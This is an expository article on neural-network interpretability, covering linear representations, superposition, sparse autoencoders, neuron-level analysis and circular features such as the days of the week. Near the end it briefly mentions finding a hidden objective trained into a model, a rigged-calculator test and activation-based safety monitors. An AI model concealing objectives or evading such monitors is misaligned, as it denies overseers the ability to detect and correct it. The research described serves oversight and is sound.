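The residual stream is linear in the layers' contributions, but those contributions depend nonlinearly on what came before. Suppose a layer turns a number h into h + max(0, h − 1). Adding 2 to h raises the result by 3 when h = 0 (from 0 to 3), but by 4 when h = 3 (from 5 to 9). A steering vector added in one layer likewise changes what every later layer adds. If being a weighted sum of layer outputs made a network linear, every network would be linear. Hewitt points out that even a network without residual connections is such a sum, with a weight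 of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest.

Hewitt also denies that each part of a layer reads or writes linearly. An MLP starts with weighted sums of its inputs, but then applies a nonlinear function. Hewitt's point about writing depends partly on architecture, because it assumes a normalising step after the MLP. LLaMA-2 normalises the input instead, so the MLP's output is an exact weighted sum of fixed vectors, although the weights are still nonlinear functions of the input. The residual stream can also be a sum of layer outputs without being a sum of concepts. For example, a layer could add an unrelated vector for each of nine coloured shapes, with no separate vectors for colour and shape.

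There are weaker reasons to expect directions in inner layers. Hewitt thinks residual connections probably make it easier to learn functions that use information additively. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the many linear maps inside a network favour features that such maps can handle with little distortion. Normalisation may also favour information stored in an activation's direction, because it changes the activation's length. Garg and colleagues emphasise that the next layer can easily read linear features. These factors make linear storage convenient, but a later layer with enough spare neurons could undo a nonlinear encoding, so we should expect a tendency towards linear representations, with exceptions.

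Yang and colleagues found some evidence about how nonlinear functions affect the tendency. They proved that in very wide two-layer networks, applying either of two common types of nonlinear function never makes steps more parallel and generally makes them less so. They then removed the nonlinear function from the MLP just before the final activations of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. The steps became more parallel for all 18 language pairs they tested, with 80 word pairs each. Linear probes generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

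Their theory of deep linear networks also predicts that steps become more parallel from layer to layer if they are more parallel in the targets than in the inputs. Small image networks followed this pattern. Lee and colleagues report that sentiment probes and steering vectors work best in the middle layers of language models. This suggests a less simple progression in those models, though probe accuracy does not directly measure how parallel the steps are.

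## Storing more features than dimensions

An activation in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be mutually orthogonal. That seems too few for a model that can write about many thousands of people, places, books and software functions. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, the model therefore seems to need superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions.

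Directions can be combined, so the size of a model's vocabulary doesn't determine how many features it needs. Twelve yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish 4,096 kinds of thing. But general properties such as "male", "French" and "nineteenth-century novelist" don't separate Flaubert from Zola, and a model that stores different facts about the two needs more specific features. The case for superposition depends on how many of these specific features a model has, which nobody has counted.

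### How many directions fit

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a typical size of 1/√n, or about 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. A feature with a value of 1 therefore typically changes the reading along an unrelated direction by about 0.02. Some pairs overlap much more. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them is about 0.16.

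Garg and colleagues use a standard bound to show how many directions fit if no cosine may exceed a limit μ. For a random pair, the probability of exceeding it is at most 2 exp(−nμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs of m directions gives less than m² exp(−nμ²/2). If that is at most 1, some set of m directions must satisfy the limit, so there is room for at least

m = exp(nμ²/4)

directions. For n = 2,048 and μ = 0.2, this is about 780 million. For μ = 0.1 it is only 167, which is a useless guarantee, since the space has 2,048 exactly orthogonal directions. Capacity can therefore be enormous, but it depends heavily on how much overlap the model can tolerate. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated from token vectors that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has room for about 40 million directions, but the method uses a cut-off for ordinary overlaps where the formula requires the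 largest one, and Guha considers the absolute numbers unreliable.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores features a, b and c in a plane, at angles of 120° to each other:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. The table shows the results when the network reads each feature by projecting onto its vector and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative readings with zero.

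| Active features (value 1) | Activation | Readings of a, b, c | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature gives the correct readings. Two active features each appear at half strength, and three cancel out, leaving the same activation as when no feature is active.

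The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually inactive. If each of three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, only 43% do.

### Toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce such arrangements, using networks whose features the researchers had chosen themselves. This demonstration was the paper's contribution, since the idea of superposition was already familiar from earlier interpretability work and from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums.

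Each network took a list x of n feature values, compressed it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tried to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, Wᵀ projects h onto each of them, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

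In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

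The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two equally important features in one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store both, as +1 and −1, so that the readings are wrong only when both features are active and the expected error is p²/3. As p falls, this interference error shrinks in proportion to p², faster than the roughly linear error from ignoring a feature. Superposition gives the smaller error whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller.

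In the trained networks, the switch between arrangements was abrupt. Larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, arranged many of their features in opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. When one feature in a pentagon became more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. The researchers suspected that these shapes were at least partly specific to their toy model, and thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

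### Storing features and reading them

When a and b are both active in the triangle, the readings are wrong, but the correct values can still be recovered from them. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into the correct values, (1, 1, 0). This rule works whenever at most two features are active, whatever their positive values. It isn't a linear probe, because which reading is lowest depends on the activation.

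Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions linear storage and linear reading each require. They consider m features, of which at most k are active at once. The activation is always a sum of feature vectors, and the decoder has to recover the features' values for every combination of k features.

| Decoder | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions required |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | O(k log(m/k)) | |
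| Linear, to within a fixed error | O(k² log m) | Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) |

The symbols O and Ω mean "at most" and "at least", up to a constant factor. For linear reading, the factor depends on the permitted error. With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the formula for nonlinear reading by 8 and the lower bound for linear reading by 40. Linear storage therefore doesn't guarantee linear reading in the same number of dimensions. The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, where the decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the activation. This search takes far more computation than one transformer layer can do.

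To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues use random vectors of length 1, with each feature's own vector as its probe. If no cosine exceeds μ, then k active features with values of at most 1 change any reading by less than kμ. For a permitted error ε, one can therefore set μ = ε/k, and the formula for random directions gives

d = 4k² ln(m) / ε²

The next table uses ε = 0.5, which is enough to tell a feature with a value of 1 from an absent one.

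| Features active at once | Dimensions for 1 million features | Dimensions for 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 880 | 1,330 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 133,000 |

Storing a thousand times as many features takes only 50% more dimensions, but doubling the number active at once takes four times as many dimensions. The number of features active at once therefore limits a model much more than the total number it stores.

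The lower bound holds for any choice of vectors and probes, even if a feature's probe differs from its vector. With too few dimensions, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating k of those features alone would make the reading too inaccurate. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help much, because neither changes the order of the readings, so they can't create a threshold that separates inputs with the feature from those without it if none existed before.

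These guarantees hold for even the worst combination of features, but typical combinations interfere much less. With random directions in d dimensions, k active features usually disturb a reading by about √(k/d). For a million features in 2,048 dimensions, the guarantee covers only 3 active features. With 10 active, the typical disturbance is still only 0.07, and an absent feature will almost never read above 0.5. With 100 active, the disturbance is 0.22, and about 12,000 absent features would read above 0.5. The practical limit in this example is around 20 active features. In real text, related features tend to occur together, so a model's limit could be higher or lower depending on how it arranges their directions.

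The next layer may not read every feature, even though any one of them can be read. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron, so it can't pick out each of an exponentially large number of features separately.

### The return to neurons

Superposition became popular partly because it explained why many neurons (the hidden units of a network's MLPs) are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. This explanation led many researchers to move from studying individual neurons to training sparse autoencoders, which are meant to undo superposition by learning a large dictionary of directions.

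Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two neurons store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are orthogonal and don't outnumber the neurons.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He had helped to find the original example, in which InceptionV1 seemed to hide a car feature among neurons for dogs. On re-examination, no later neuron read the car feature from that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural improvements, with the same training data and model size. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than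 combining unrelated concepts. The toy networks described above couldn't do this because their features were independent and didn't fall into categories.

Each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has two poles, because its activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Some apparently unrelated responses developed from the same earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

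A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

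inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a full explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of them. Specific tasks may need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

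Some of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

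This finding fits the linear representation hypothesis well. Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so a neuron whose output has one clear meaning is a feature with its own direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering with these output vectors works about as well as trained methods. If neurons are as interpretable as this work suggests, researchers can read many of a model's directions directly from its weights instead of training a separate network to find them.

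The residual stream can hold features in superposition even if individual neurons are interpretable. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all of which write to a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be orthogonal. If even 1% of the neurons represented separate features that weren't combinations of one another, there would be more features than dimensions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained models close to their full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The stream needs it much more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

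## Sparse autoencoders as evidence

Probes and word pairs can only find concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance. If a residual stream holds far more features than it has dimensions, researchers won't have thought of most of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features without a list of concepts or labelled data. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions by training to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few of them. SAEs have produced millions of directions, many of them easy to describe, and researchers often cite these as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. But the method assumes much of the hypothesis from the start, so its results support the hypothesis only where they could have come out differently.

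### How an SAE learns its dictionary

The encoder, the first layer of an SAE, turns an activation x into a long list of strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then uses the strengths to add up directions:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

An entry in the dictionary is a latent. It has a direction dᵢ, which is the same for every input, and a strength fᵢ, which depends on the input. Because of the ReLU, a latent can be completely inactive. The numbers bᵢ and c are offsets. Training minimises the average of

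‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The directions usually have length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

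The penalty also makes the strengths too small. Suppose an activation is 1 times the direction of one latent, and the SAE gives that latent strength f. The loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 for λ = 0.2. With the same λ, a feature with a true strength below 0.1 gets a strength of 0. Many later SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a top-k SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

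In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used SAEs instead of more powerful dictionary learning methods, partly because those methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder does roughly what one MLP layer can do, so if the encoder can extract a feature, the model's next layer probably could too.

### What a good fit shows

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) state the assumptions behind SAEs: each feature is a single direction, features combine by addition, and only a few are active at once. The decoder's formula enforces the first two assumptions, and the penalty or the top-k rule enforces sparsity. If a model's activations violated all three assumptions, an SAE would still return a dictionary of directions, but with a larger reconstruction error or more active latents.

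A low reconstruction error shows that sums of a few directions approximate the activations, but not that the model computes with those directions. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a hypothetical space in which every sentence is a point and the distance between points matches the difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near those about other blue things and those about other boats. An SAE works somewhat like a clustering method, so it might fit this space well and return latents for "blue" and "boat", even though the clusters are only a by-product of arranging sentences by meaning.

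Sparse autoencoders aren't trained to produce latents that people can describe, or whose descriptions predict how changing them affects the model's output. Latents that pass these tests are therefore better evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than a low reconstruction error.

### The first results

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a latent's interpretability, they had GPT-4 describe the texts that activated it, then had a language model use the description to predict how strongly the latent would activate on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for parts of people's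 names scored 0.33, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

On average, the latents scored much higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal or independent component analysis. But this advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 the latents did about as well as independent components, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later latents may be harder to describe from the input alone, because they have more to do with what the model is about to output.

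They also tested whether the latents affected the model's predictions. They gave the model texts to complete, such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They then ran it on the same text with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied the strengths of selected latents from that run into the original one. This brought the predictions closer to those for the "Vanessa" text, and it took fewer changes than editing principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. The sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close, because they left out more of each activation.

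Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One member of the team rated how interpretable latents and neurons were, without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have one meaning judging only by their strongest activations. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

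The latents' effects on the output also matched their descriptions. Given a description of when a latent is active, Claude could identify the tokens that the latent promotes with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. When the team held a latent at a high strength, the model wrote text that fitted the description. The SAE's training used no information about the model's output, so this agreement is good evidence that the model uses these directions.

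The comparison with neurons now looks less decisive, partly because it came from a tiny model. Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but he now attributes such results largely to weak tools and old models.

It was very unclear in 2023 whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. In the smallest dictionary, 2% of latents were "dead", meaning that none of 10 million tokens activated them. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million working latents.

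The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. One responded to both code with security flaws and general discussions of security flaws. A coincidence of wording is a less plausible explanation for latents like these than for a latent that responds to a single token.

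Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of four latents that they had picked for being easy to interpret. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. The strongest activations almost always matched the latents' descriptions, but the Golden Gate latent also activated weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. This would be expected if activation strength measures how much evidence there is for the bridge. Bricken and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in their model, point out that it could also mean that a latent lies at a slight angle to the right direction.

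### How the latents are arranged

The directions in dictionaries trained on real models form groups, whereas early toy models of superposition spread their features as far apart as possible. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related meanings, such as those for Arabic script, point in similar directions. Li and colleagues measured this in Google's Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. They grouped latents that were active in the same passages of 256 tokens, without using the latents' directions. The groups also lay in different parts of the space, by margins of 74 and 954 standard deviations on two tests. One group contained latents for code and mathematics.

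Li and colleagues also looked for parallel steps between latents, like those between word vectors, and at first found mostly noise. This may be because word length was one of the main axes in the model's own early activations. The step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" differed from the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" partly because "Switzerland" is a long word. Removing such axes made the steps much more parallel.

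For concepts that a researcher chooses in advance, the angles between directions reflect how people relate those concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of antonyms such as "beautiful" and "ugly" rather than from an SAE. They projected 360 words onto each direction in two Llama models and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Two directions had a higher cosine when people's ratings on the corresponding scales were more strongly correlated. If the 32 directions were orthogonal, any three axes would account for 9% of their variation, but the top three accounted for over 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Steering a word towards "beautiful" also changed how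 the model rated it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosines.

Apollo Research concludes that even a perfect list of latents, each with an accurate description, would not fully explain an activation space. If one placed the same latents along random, nearly orthogonal directions, the list would still be correct, but the space would lose information that the model probably uses. For example, some groups of latents form circles, such as the days of the week arranged in order. On this view, the picture of many independent directions is incomplete, and a better theory might replace it while still explaining why SAEs work as well as they do.

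### The part that SAEs miss

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65% of their variance, so up to 35% may be missing. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself, because even random directions can partly reconstruct a random activation. In a space of 8,000 dimensions, one could generate 34 million random directions and add up the 300 that best align with the activation. With suitable scaling, the sum would explain about 40% of the variance.

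A more meaningful test is to replace the real activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. When Bricken and colleagues did this, the model lost 21% of the benefit it gets from its MLP. Their largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5%. Gao and colleagues got a worse result on GPT-4. With their 16-million-latent dictionary in place, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

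If the error falls as the dictionary grows, that doesn't show whether the missing part consists of rare features or nonlinear structure. Defenders can attribute it to rare features, which a larger dictionary would eventually cover, and Bricken and colleagues do expect a long tail of these. But a larger dictionary can also approximate curved or otherwise nonlinear structure more closely by using more directions.

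### Different dictionaries from the same activations

The latents that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary, whereas a good method should find roughly the same set each time if the model has one definite set of features. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts.

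Splitting can reveal real distinctions. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted general words such as "denominator", while a more specific one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of very specific features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. However, the splits don't form a neat tree, because latents from a smaller dictionary sometimes merge in a larger one.

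Dictionaries of the same size can differ as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random initialization between runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared between runs. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than top-k ones. Some latents are very stable. Those for DNA and Hebrew in Bricken and colleagues' transformer had counterparts in a second transformer, with correlations of 0.92. It seems reasonable to trust latents that keep reappearing, but a single dictionary is weak evidence for the strong version of the hypothesis because it is one of many possible descriptions of the activations.

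### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make an SAE split up concepts that the model represents cleanly. Let a and d be orthogonal unit vectors, where a represents "animal" and d represents what distinguishes dogs from other animals. If we ignore what distinguishes cats, a text about a cat gives the activation a, and a text about a dog gives a + d. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations exactly.

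| Directions in the dictionary | Cat text | Dog text |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | 1 × a, penalty 1 | 1 × a + 1 × d, penalty 2 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | 1 × a, penalty 1 | 1.41 × (a + d)/√2, penalty 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the smaller penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can produce the required activations by reading the animal latent with a − d, which gives 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, and the merged latent with 1.41 × d, which gives 0 for the cat and 1.41 for the dog. Training a top-k SAE also favours the merger, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

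This is called feature absorption. In Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies, a + d is the vector for the category "dog", so the merged latent is not a mistake in itself. But the latent for "animal" now does not activate on dogs. Anyone who labelled it an animal detector based on its strongest examples would be wrong about one of the most common animals. The merger works only because every dog is an animal. If d often occurred without a, the dictionary would still need a separate latent for d.

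*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found feature absorption in language models by asking which letter a word begins with. A latent that seemed to track words beginning with "s" was inactive on some of them, such as "short", where a latent for the word itself carried the first-letter information instead.

One remedy is to build the hierarchy into training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activations on its own. Suppose the smallest contains only the animal latent. If this latent is active on a dog text, the remaining error is d, whose squared length is 1. If it is inactive, the error is a + d, whose squared length is 2. Absorption still reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers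 the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. A penalty that large would shrink a latent's strength from 1 to 0.15.

Nested dictionaries do show less absorption in practice. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight kinds of test. The nested design was slightly worse on the usual measure of progress, rebuilding activations with few latents, but much better at separating concepts. Gains on the usual measure did not reliably improve results on the other tests, so the SAE that scores best on it may not be the one whose latents are closest to the model's own features.

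### Random models and simple probes

A latent can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of their transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and found that latents from random and trained models got similar scores on an automated test like the one Cunningham and colleagues had used.

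The two findings are compatible. A latent that responds to a single token scores highly because a simple description predicts how strongly it activates. Such latents can also appear in a network with random weights, because its activations still carry information about which token it received. High scores alone are therefore poor evidence of learned concepts. This objection is weaker for abstract latents that respond to a concept across several languages or in both text and images. It is weakest for latents whose effects on the output match their descriptions, because random weights would give no reason to expect such a match.

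If SAEs recovered a model's real features, we would also hope that their latents made better detectors than directions learned from scratch. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by building classifiers for 113 datasets from small sets of latents and comparing them with standard methods, including linear probes on the activations. They chose conditions in which latents ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built from latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

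This result counts against SAEs rather than against the hypothesis. The linear probes did well, so the concepts were linearly readable. Probes also have an advantage because they are trained on labels for the concept they have to detect. An SAE may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. Li and colleagues mention an exercise in which teams had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. One team found it quickly by looking at which latents were active when the model behaved suspiciously.

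### Each design finds its own geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the choice of encoder limits which concepts an SAE can detect. For example, if a model stores three concepts at the points 1, 2 and 3 along one line, a ReLU latent can isolate 1 or 3 but not 2, because it is active on only one side of a boundary. An SAE that keeps only the largest of several latents can isolate 2. If its three latents have the readings 2x − 1, 4x − 4 and 6x − 9, the second is largest at x = 2, where the readings are 3, 4 and 3, but not at x = 1 or x = 3.

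In experiments on artificial data and on real models, Hindupur and colleagues found that common SAEs missed concepts that no flat boundary can separate, and worked poorly when some concepts needed more dimensions than others. A new SAE designed to handle both cases recovered concepts that the others had missed. Researchers who use only one kind of SAE are therefore likely to find the features that suit it, and can't treat a failure to find other features as evidence that the model lacks them.

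### From dictionaries to descriptions

By late 2026, two of the groups that had done most to develop SAEs had changed their research priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods it could test on practical safety problems. Anthropic has put much of its effort into translating activations directly into text.

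*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) argues that SAEs are limited because they can express an interpretation only as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary, and someone still has to work out what the entries mean. A natural language autoencoder replaces the weighted sum with a written description. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and describes it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

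The copies first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation, after which they explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many details are false. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

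In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes to the other rhyme words. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and used the difference as a steering vector. With steering, the model replaced "rabbit" with another word about half the time, most often "mouse" or "house".

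A good reconstruction from text is weak evidence that features are directions. The network that rebuilds the activation is large and nonlinear, so it could decode almost any encoding, as an overly powerful probe could. Steering tests the hypothesis more directly because it adds a vector, but a success rate of one half is modest support.

Researchers still use SAEs in this work. When Opus 4.6 correctly answered 491 to a sum after a rigged calculator had returned 492, the written descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing the influence of SAE latents on the answer, and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Across many examples, the latents mostly supported the themes of the descriptions but were often too broad to confirm the details.

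In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved its main effort from breaking models down into interpretable components to safety work likely to produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

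## Features that need more than one direction

If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a sparse autoencoder needs several latents to cover it, and a researcher who inspects the latents one at a time may never notice the circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (previously titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*), Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such circles and tested whether models use them.

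### When a feature cannot be split

Any two unrelated features together fill a plane, so filling a plane does not make something a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

1. The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
2. The inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

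Latitude and longitude nearly meet the first condition, so a model that stores both has two features. Dog breeds meet the second if each breed has its own axis, because the "poodle" coordinate is zero for every other breed. A feature that can't be split either way is irreducible.

A circle can't be split in either way. For any choice of axes, one coordinate of a point on the circle gives information about the other. No straight line passes through more than two of the seven evenly spaced points for the days, so no coordinate is zero for most of them. Real activations never fit the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The first is the least information the two coordinates share under any rotation, and the second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line.

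### The week as a circle

Put Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 360/7 ≈ 51.4° further round.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

"Three days later" is then a rotation by 154.3°, which turns (x, y) into

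(−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y)

Applied to Friday, this gives (1, 0), which is Monday.

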